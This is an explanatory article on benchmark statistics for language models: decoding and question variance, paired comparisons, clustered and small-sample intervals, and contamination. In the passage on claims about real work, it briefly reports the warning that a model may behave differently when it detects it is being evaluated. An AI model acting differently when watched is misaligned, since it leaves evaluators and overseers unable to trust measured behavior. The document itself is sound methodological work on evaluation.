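# Sampling variance and generalization in language model evaluation

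## What is a benchmark score evidence of?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Developers and researchers measure the abilities of these models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually one number, such as 80% on a set of competition math problems, and many readers take it as a description of the model.

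A benchmark score depends partly on chance, because the model could have answered the same questions differently and the benchmark's builders could have picked different questions. *Sampling variance* is the resulting spread in scores. *Generalization* is the broader question of whether a result on the benchmark's questions also holds for other questions. An evaluator can rerun the benchmark until the average score hardly changes, but every run uses the same questions, so a steady average can still be a poor guide to how the model does on others.

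Benchmarking is older than language models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the US defense research agency, which in the late 1980s began to publish training data for well-specified problems and to judge competing systems on data they had never seen. The test data must be new because a system that handles unfamiliar examples has presumably learned something about the problem, rather than just repeating examples it may have seen before. Language models learn from text gathered across the internet, where benchmarks also circulate, so we can't assume that the test data are new to them.

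### From questions to a score

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks an evaluation into selecting questions, scoring the model on each one and aggregating the scores. A *question*, or item, is one task that the grader scores on its own. For a coding agent (a model that uses tools such as a code editor), one question may be as large as fixing a bug in a real software project. Each answer the model generates is a *decoding sample*. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare a final number with an answer key, or a second language model that follows a marking scheme.

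A *run* is one pass over all the questions, with one decoding sample for each. *Pass@1* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in a run, and evaluators often average it over several runs.

A benchmark score is evidence about a model together with its settings. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record how much reasoning the model may write before it answers and which company's servers ran it. The same underlying model can perform materially differently from one provider to another.

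### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a setting below one makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, while a setting above one gives the other tokens a better chance. At zero, the software picks the likeliest token every time. One unlucky draw early in a math solution can lead to a wrong answer.

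The random draws depend on a *seed*, a number that fixes the outcome of a random process. A decoding seed fixes the random choices made when the model generates answers, and a training seed fixes those made during training. If an evaluator reuses one decoding seed and everything else stays the same, repeated runs give identical results, but they don't show how the score would change with another seed.

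In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all chance from a model's output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers asked an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the researchers made the order independent of server load, all 1,000 responses were identical. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar and translation benchmark, describes the remaining variation at temperature zero as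 small and confined to the few questions where two options are almost equally likely.

Often the user has no such choice. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, cites documentation from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to that documentation, DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting, but the setting has no effect. The experimenter sent that model the same problem twice at temperature zero and received the same correct answer with two different derivations.

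Lowering the temperature can remove some of the noise in a score, but it can also change what the score measures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from one third to 1. At normal temperature, the model's expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions, so the expected score rises to 75%.

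### Random error in a small example

Suppose a benchmark has 30 contest problems, and a model always solves 21 of them, never solves 3, and has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 6. Its long-run average is 24 out of 30, or 80%, but its score on a single run can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of those 6 it solves.

*Variance* is the average squared distance between a result and its long-run average. Each coin-flip problem adds a quarter to the variance of the number of right answers, for a total of 1.5. The square root of that is about 1.2 problems, or 4.1 percentage points, which is the *standard error* of a one-run score. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average for one stated source of randomness, here the drawing of new answers. Averaging over 64 runs divides the standard error by the square root of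 64, to 0.5 points.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a 64-run average of 80% gives an interval from 79% to 81%. The 95% is a property of the method used to calculate the interval. If the method's assumptions hold and the evaluator repeats the whole 64-run exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals will contain the true value.

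All the spread in this calculation is *decoding variance*, the variation from drawing new answers to the same questions (some papers call it prediction noise). Because the 30 problems never changed, the calculation includes no *question variance*, or data noise, which is the variation that would come from drawing a different set of questions from the same source.

The score also depends on how the evaluator combines the marks. If a problem counts as solved when any of its 64 answers is right, the same 1,920 answers give a score of 90%. That score is the share of problems the model can solve when given 64 attempts at each.

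### Four claims

People use a score like this 80% to support claims of very different reach:

1. **The result of this run.** On one occasion, the grader marked a certain number of the 30 answers as correct.
2. **Benchmark accuracy.** This is the model's expected score on these 30 fixed questions, the average it would approach over endless runs with the same settings.
3. **Generalized accuracy.** This is its expected score over the *superpopulation*, the imagined larger pool from which the 30 questions are treated as a random draw.
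4. **Performance in the work the benchmark stands for.** In the example that might be solving the mathematical problems that engineers or researchers actually have.

The names of the two accuracies come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to its *New Report* (2026), evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure without making clear which one they mean.

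Establishing the result of a run requires only a record of the answers and a grader that marks them correctly. The International Network recommends checking automated marks against human ones on a representative sample. Establishing benchmark accuracy requires repeated runs under unchanged settings. More runs bring the average closer to its long-run value, and 64 runs give a good estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka have no separate step from a run's result to benchmark accuracy, because their formula treats a model as a function with one output for each input. Random decoding adds this step for language models, and it is the easiest one to support with evidence.

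Generalized accuracy requires a different kind of evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are sufficient together: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Running the model again on the same 30 questions doesn't help meet any of these conditions. If the questions are random draws, Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 6 points for the 80% score, twelve times the standard error from decoding alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that no one can directly test whether the questions are random draws. Contest organizers choose problems deliberately, and benchmark builders filter them.

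The most direct evidence therefore comes from a new set of questions. A *fresh replica* is a test set that the models have not seen and that matches an old benchmark in subject, format and difficulty. Withholding the questions from the start serves a similar purpose. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, a July 2026 program that tests models on data their developers cannot access.

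An older case from image recognition shows that the ranking of models can carry over to new data even when their scores do not. In 2019 a team collected new photographs by the procedure originally used for ImageNet, a long-used benchmark of labeled photographs, and retested well-known models on them. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, the models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The team suspected that the drop came more from small differences in how the two sets were collected than from any fitting of models to the old set.

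Claims about real work need all of this, plus an argument that the results hold up on other tests of the same ability and under other ways of scoring, and that the questions contain what matters in the work. The scoring rule can be a weak point. The ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model scored full marks if it guessed that breed along with tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but failed if it guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, which are all plausible in a photograph of a dog on a street. Test conditions can also differ from use. The International Network warns that a model's behavior may change when the input contains cues that it is being evaluated.

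### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Random error shrinks as the evaluator averages over more draws from the source that produced it. *Systematic error* is a gap between what is measured and what is claimed, and repeating the measurement does not change it.

In the example with 30 problems, 6 of the 21 sure successes might have been in the model's training data, complete with answers. If the model would otherwise have solved each of those 6 half the time, its average without that exposure would have been 70%. The 80% is still correct as benchmark accuracy, because the model does score 80% on these questions, but it is ten points too high as an estimate for new problems of the same kind. Another 64 runs, or even 6,000, would not reduce that error.

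This example is a case of *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests in a model's training data. *Benchmark overfitting* means choosing or training models so that they do better on one benchmark than on equally hard questions outside it. It can happen without contamination, as when a developer tries twenty versions of a model and keeps whichever scores highest on these 30 problems. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the questions or conditions of the test and those the claim is about. A model that does well on problems with a whole-number answer may do worse for a user who wants a proof, even if its developer did nothing wrong.

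Suppose an evaluator reports a score "averaged over 64 runs, plus or minus 0.5". The margin is evidence about benchmark accuracy, but readers mistake it for the margin on generalized accuracy or on performance at work. With 6,400 runs, the margin would fall to 0.05, but the sampling uncertainty about new questions would stay at about 6 points, and any systematic error would add to that.

### A typical results sentence

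The following sentence is invented, but its form is common:

> On ContestMath-30, Model X solves 80.0% ± 0.5 of competition problems (averaged over 64 runs), a robust demonstration of expert-level mathematical reasoning.

The benchmark's name, the 80.0% score and the 64 runs are well supported. The "± 0.5" is almost as well supported, but a reader cannot tell whether it is a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. For the model in the example, a 95% interval would be ± 1.0.

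Whether a model "solves" a problem depends on the grader. If the grader compares only final answers, a lucky guess at the end of a faulty derivation counts as a solution. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines a similar claim, that an agent "achieves 82%" on a benchmark. For the five widely used agent benchmark setups it covers, nobody had assessed the judging step in a way its authors could quantify. The paper concludes that a score of 82% on such a test does not establish 82% of the intended capability.

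"Of competition problems" goes beyond the evidence because it covers all such problems, and the model attempted only 30. "Robust" is true of new answers to those 30 problems but untested for anything else. "Expert-level" needs scores from human experts on the same questions, along with the uncertainty in those scores. "Mathematical reasoning" names an ability that contest problems sample only in part, and the 64 runs provide no evidence that they sample it well.

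Without those words, the sentence would read: "Model X averaged 80.0% over 64 runs on the 30 questions of ContestMath-30, with a standard error of 0.5 points from the drawing of new answers."

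## What does running a model many times on the same questions measure?

Repeated runs measure how much a score varies when the model samples new answers and nothing else changes. The average score is a good estimate of the model's accuracy on the benchmark. Averaging also makes the score a somewhat better predictor of performance on other questions, up to a limit that can be derived exactly.

### Two parts of the variance

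Miller writes the score on one question as a sum, s = x + e, where x is the model's expected score on that question and e is the random amount by which the score of one particular answer differs from x. If answers are marked right or wrong, x is the model's chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 70%, x is 0.7, and e is 0.3 after a right answer and −0.7 after a wrong one. Over many answers to the same question, e averages to zero.

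Now suppose the question is itself a random draw from the superpopulation. Call the average of x over that whole pool μ, which is the model's generalized accuracy. One score then misses μ by

> s − μ = (x − μ) + e

Squaring the right-hand side gives (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)e + e². The middle term averages to zero, because e averages to zero on every question, easy or hard. The two squares that remain are the *law of total variance*:

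> total variance = question variance + decoding variance

Question variance is the average of (x − μ)², so it is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. Decoding variance is the average of e².

A benchmark score is an average over n questions, so if the questions are independent draws, its variance is the total divided by n. If the model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the marks, good and bad luck partly cancel and the decoding variance falls to one K-th. The question is equally hard all K times, so the question variance stays as it was:

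> variance of the score = (question variance + decoding variance ÷ K) ÷ n

More runs reduce one term, while more questions reduce both.

### A hundred questions, 64 answers each

Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, so that x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The question variance is then 1/12. A single answer to a question has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over the pool. For a benchmark of 100 such questions, the formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

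| Answers per question | From decoding alone | Counting the choice of questions too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 6,400 | 0.05 | 2.9 |

With K = 64 answers per question, the standard error is about 0.5 points for benchmark accuracy and about 2.9 for generalized accuracy. For generalized accuracy, a second answer removes a third of the total variance and four answers remove half, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. Miller advises stopping once the decoding variance divided by K is well below the question variance. Halving the 2.9-point standard error would require about 400 questions.

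An evaluator can easily underestimate the uncertainty in generalized accuracy by treating all 6,400 marks as if they came from different questions. The usual formula then gives a standard error of 0.6 points, which is nearly five times too small.

Repeated runs can also show how difficult each question is. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen measure a question's difficulty by the share of its answers that are correct. They combine this share with the question's meaning in a map that helps benchmark builders find faulty questions.

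### Why temperature zero does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero and running the test once to avoid decoding noise. In the same example of a true/false test with evenly spread difficulties, a model at temperature zero always answers correctly when x is above one half and incorrectly when x is below it. This eliminates the decoding variance but triples the question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 100 questions is 5 percentage points, the same as for one ordinary run, but repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

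Real data show the same tradeoff. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, at two temperatures. The total noise was about the same at both, but decoding noise was the larger part at 0.8 and question noise was the larger part at 0.2.

When the answer is a single token, an evaluator can remove decoding noise by using the probability that the model gives to the correct token, which is x, the model's expected score on that question. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer.

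Setting the temperature to zero also often fails to make the output repeatable, because of the rounding differences that the Thinking Machines study found. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how this rounding affects benchmark scores. It tested four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware setups, which combined two types of GPU (the chips that run the models), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). In BF16, a common 16-bit number format with large rounding errors, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the setups. In the 32-bit format FP32, the standard deviation was zero.

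The two models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. A long answer has more places where two tokens are almost equally likely, and choosing a different token at one of them can change everything after it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave both about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding hardly affects token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but matters between 0.2 and 0.8. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero, and several randomly sampled runs with error bars for anyone who can run them.

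How much results vary between runs at temperature zero depends on the setup. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that locate items on a computer screen, three temperature-zero evaluations on different GPUs of the same type all scored 278 out of 510. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two temperature-zero runs of one model. Even in *WinDOM*, the setup removed only decoding noise, not the variation that comes from the choice of questions, because all three evaluations used the same 510 questions.

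### When two models answer the same questions

The case for many runs looks modest so far, but it is much stronger for finding out which of two similar models is better.

If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores question by question. This cancels much of the effect of question difficulty, since a hard question lowers both scores, but it doesn't cancel any of the decoding noise, because the two models sample their answers independently.

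Suppose two models answer the 100 questions above, and their chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.9. The question variance of the difference is 1/60, while the decoding variance is 1/6 for each model, or 1/3 in total. The standard error of the difference is 5.9 points with one answer per question and 1.5 points with 64. A lead of 3 points is therefore about half a standard error with one answer per question, but just over the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors with 64. If we didn't subtract the two models' scores question by question, the standard error with 64 answers would still be 4.1 points.

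Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured the noise for all pairs of models on many benchmarks to see how closely real models resemble this example. The calculation starts from a table with one row per question and the scores of K answers in each row. The average variance within rows estimates decoding variance, and the variance of the row averages estimates question variance.

When K, the number of runs per question, is small, the estimated question variance is too high and the estimated decoding variance is too low. Each question's average score still contains some luck, which makes the questions look more different than they are, and the scores for each question sit too close to their own average. Wang corrects both estimates by dividing the average within-question variance by K − 1, then subtracting the result from the question variance and adding it to the decoding variance. For a pair of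 models, the correction is the sum of the two models' corrections.

This correction matters most for pairs, where little question variance remains. Wang tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by estimating question variance from five answers per question and comparing the result with the variance computed from about 1,000 real answers per question. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

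In paired comparisons, decoding noise usually exceeded question noise. On MATH500, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the decoding part. It was about a sixth of the decoding part for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Averaging 36 answers per question for those two models would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a model scoring near 50% needs to be about 12 points ahead to distinguish its lead from noise in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing and averaging reduce the required lead to 2 to 4 points.

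Wang also found that the total noise of a paired comparison is predictable from one model's score. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to the ordinary standard error of a single model's score. On 500 questions at 50% accuracy, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a reader can quickly compare a published lead with the expected noise.

The pattern reversed on CRUXEval at temperature 0.2, except when the models reasoned before answering. It may also not hold on tests with graded marks, since all of Wang's data come from right-or-wrong scoring. A model's average score can also differ from the result that matters to a user. In one of Wang's examples, one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 90% of the time, but both score 100% if each gives its most common answer out of many.

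Averaging over runs is well worth the extra compute for developers who test small changes to a model. It helps much less in estimating how good a single model is, because there is no second score on the same questions to cancel the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

### "A Sober Look"

In early 2025 many groups reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a checker marks correct, had made small models much better at math. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested how well such claims hold up in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They first ran nine open-weight models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the decoding seed. One of the three test sets was AIME'24, which has the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage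 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the spread across seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is more likely the gap between the lowest and highest runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. In their own results, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are mostly between 3 and 8 points, which is still large enough for two runs of the same model to differ by 10 points by chance. They recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.

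Scores also varied with hardware. Across five computing clusters, one 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points and a 7-billion-parameter model's by up to 6. Some of this variation is ordinary decoding noise that remains after averaging. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Switching evaluation programs didn't change one model's score of 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

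The team then re-evaluated published models under one standard setup, with ten seeds for each of the small benchmarks. They included AIME'25, the following year's problems. The table gives a selection of the results, as the average score and the standard deviation across runs:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| *R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point)* | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1, reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
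| STILL-3, reinforcement learning | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| *Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point)* | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| LIMR, reinforcement learning | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting point)* | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B, trained on worked solutions | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

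The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the models and found no significant gain. Among the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, they found robust improvement across benchmarks only in DeepScaleR.

Their verdict on some of the others is a little harsh. They argue that the gains fall within the range of the starting model's own runs, but an average of ten runs varies far less than a single run. STILL-3 beats its starting model by 6 points on AIME'24, with a decoding standard error of about 2.3 points on the difference, so the lead is probably real on those 30 problems. On AIME'25 the lead shrinks to 1.7 points, which is well within the noise.

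LIMR gained 10 points on AIME'24, more than six times the decoding standard error of the difference, but lost a point on AIME'25. Running more seeds on AIME'24 would have made the gain look more certain, but would not have shown that it failed to carry over to new questions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting to existing benchmarks. Each year has only 30 problems, so the choice of problems may explain part of the gap. Reinforcement learning did improve some scores. Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH500, against 64.3% for the model it was trained from. Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models kept most of their gains on the 2025 problems.

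### Newer models and agents

Later studies have found similar noise in agents, which can take hundreds of steps on one task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested all 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread, and in one combination it cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

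The transcripts show how a small difference in wording can lead to different outcomes. In two temperature-zero runs on the same issue, a Qwen model wrote identical text for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in the expected file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

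Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These counts treat the 500 issues as fixed. One of their agents averaged 34.4% with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the issues are a random sample, the choice of issues adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to that score, and 36 runs would not reduce that added error.

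Rankings can take even longer to stabilize. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) collected 80 answers per question from 11 models on four math contests. On one contest, HMMT'25, the ranking by average score needed 44 answers per question on average to match the final ranking and stop changing. The final ranking applies only to those questions.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. A typical pairing's runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, more than the 0.0095 that separated the pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. When the researchers scored the finished programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement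 remained, which more runs on the original data could not have shown.

Some recent models' scores vary less between runs than others'. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly modify 32 web applications, the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was about 0.025 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, much larger than the 0.001 difference between those two models' scores. The paper notes that these figures do not include variation from the choice of applications.

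The variation that repeated runs leave out can be far larger than the variation between runs. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of memory in agents, used questions built from 60 templates. The standard deviation of the score across three decoding seeds was at most 0.0044. The 95% interval for the choice of templates extended 0.09 to 0.10 on either side of the score. That corresponds to a standard error of about 0.05, more than ten times the standard deviation across seeds. This is consistent with Wang's finding, which concerns differences between models that answer the same questions.

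### Decoding seeds and training seeds

All the repeated runs so far used finished models. Training again with a new seed produces a different model, because the seed affects things like the order of the training examples. A developer who claims that one training method beats another needs to know how much the result varies between training runs.

When a study reports "three seeds", the term can refer to decoding seeds or training seeds. *LongR* (2026) used three decoding seeds with one trained model, which scored between 35.8% and 37.8% on a test of long documents. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the training seed, keeping the data, method and temperature-zero decoding fixed, and found variation roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote.

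The size of this effect differs between projects. In *WinDOM*, scores from three training seeds differed by at most 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models trained to write code, found standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. All these estimates are rough because they are based on only three seeds.

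*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), which proposes a new way to train reasoning models, reports three training runs and, separately, three decoding seeds for the finished models. "A Sober Look" has only decoding seeds, with one published model for each method. Its results show whether DeepScaleR is better than the model it started from, but not whether repeating the training would produce an equally good model. Like decoding seeds, training seeds don't measure how results would change on new questions, because every retrained model is tested on the same ones.

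## What does a confidence interval on a benchmark score cover?

The confidence interval that Miller recommends, and that the open-source evaluation program Inspect can compute, is a range for generalized accuracy, the model's average score over a larger pool of questions. It assumes that the benchmark's questions are random draws from that pool. If they are, a single run is enough to estimate how far the benchmark score is likely to be from that average.

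### The standard interval

Miller describes the superpopulation as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. If the questions are independent draws from it, the *central limit theorem* applies. According to this theorem, the average of many independent draws from one pool approximately follows a bell curve, even when the individual draws do not. For a benchmark score, the curve centers on the model's generalized accuracy and its width is the standard error:

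> standard error = √(variance of the question scores ÷ n)

The evaluator estimates the variance from the n question scores, dividing the sum of squared deviations from their mean by n − 1 rather than n. If every answer is either right or wrong and a share p is right, the standard error of the mean score is almost exactly √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 75%, and the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 69% to 81%.

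One answer per question is enough for this calculation because the spread of the 200 marks already reflects both question variance and decoding variance. An evaluator with several answers per question should first average the marks for each question and then apply the formula to the 200 averages.

The "95%" here refers to repeatedly drawing new sets of 200 questions from the pool and running the model once on each set, not to rerunning the model on the same questions.

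### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks clearly break the assumption that questions are drawn independently. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. MGSM, a test of grade-school math, has the same 250 problems in ten languages.

Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which comes from the social sciences. It treats the passages or problems as the independent draws:

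> clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, counted in both orders. A product is positive if the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. At the other extreme, if the 200 questions in the example came in 40 groups of five and the model always got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error would be 6.8 points instead of 3.1, the same as for a test of 40 questions.

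Miller computed both versions on real results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H, a reading test | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow, because they ignore the grouping.

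Groups can also be nested inside larger groups. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of agents that operate a computer, in which each scenario had several configurations and the agent attempted each configuration several times. It computed 95% intervals with the *bootstrap*, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results. When only the attempts were resampled, the intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised that to 56%, and resampling scenarios too raised it to 95%.

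### Two models on the same questions

Subtracting two models' scores question by question also gives an interval for the difference in generalized accuracy. The evaluator applies the standard formula to the differences. The result is the same as

> SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. When r is positive, that term makes the paired interval sharper. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's guide, correlations between leading models on popular benchmarks are between 0.3 and 0.7.

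Suppose a second model scores 70% on the same 200 questions. The first model alone is right on 17 of them, the second alone is right on 7, and they score the same on the other 176, which makes r about 0.7. The unpaired standard error of the 5-point lead is 4.5 points, which gives an interval from −3.7 to 13.7. The paired standard error is 2.4 points, which gives an interval from 0.2 to 9.8. Both calculations use the same answers, but only the paired interval excludes zero.

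Miller gives a fictional example in which counting wins is misleading. A model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH but loses by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, so Dreadnought wins two of the three tests. With paired standard errors, clustered for MGSM, only Galleon's lead on MATH can be distinguished from noise. MATH has 5,000 questions, compared with 164 for HumanEval.

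An evaluator can use the same formulas to calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 969 independent questions. That assumes evenly spread difficulty, a correlation of 0.5 and no decoding noise. With decoding noise and only 198 questions, the smallest difference the test reliably detects is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

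### Small benchmarks

The central limit theorem describes large samples, but many current benchmarks are small because expert-written questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how the standard interval performs with few questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could measure the interval's *coverage*, which is how often it contains the true value.

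With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Coverage was even lower with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals also covered the true score less than 95% of the time.

Missing 7.5% of the time instead of 5% is a fairly small error, much smaller than the one from ignoring groups on DROP. But the 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the method does worst near 0% and 100%, where p(1 − p) is close to zero. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 21% chance of a perfect score on 30 questions. After a perfect score, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true 95%. Strong models often have high accuracies, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at high accuracies with fewer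 than 50 questions, coverage is often below 90% and sometimes as low as 60%.

For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The first is the *Wilson interval*, from 1927. The standard method estimates the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's interval instead contains every possible true accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ as √(θ(1 − θ) ÷ n). For 27 right answers out of 30, the standard interval runs from 79.3% to an impossible 100.7%, and Wilson's from 74.4% to 96.5%. For 20 out of 20, Wilson's interval is 84% to 100%.

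The second replacement is *Bayesian*. The evaluator first treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the graded answers. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting beta distribution, which has parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). A score of 20 out of 20 gives an interval of 84% to 99.9%. The choice of method hardly matters for the 200-question example, where Wilson's interval is 68.6% to 80.5%.

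The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage in complicated designs. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions, even intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy less often than stated. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy reached the stated coverage. Their main experiments favored the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When they tried other starting distributions, its coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the central-limit intervals.

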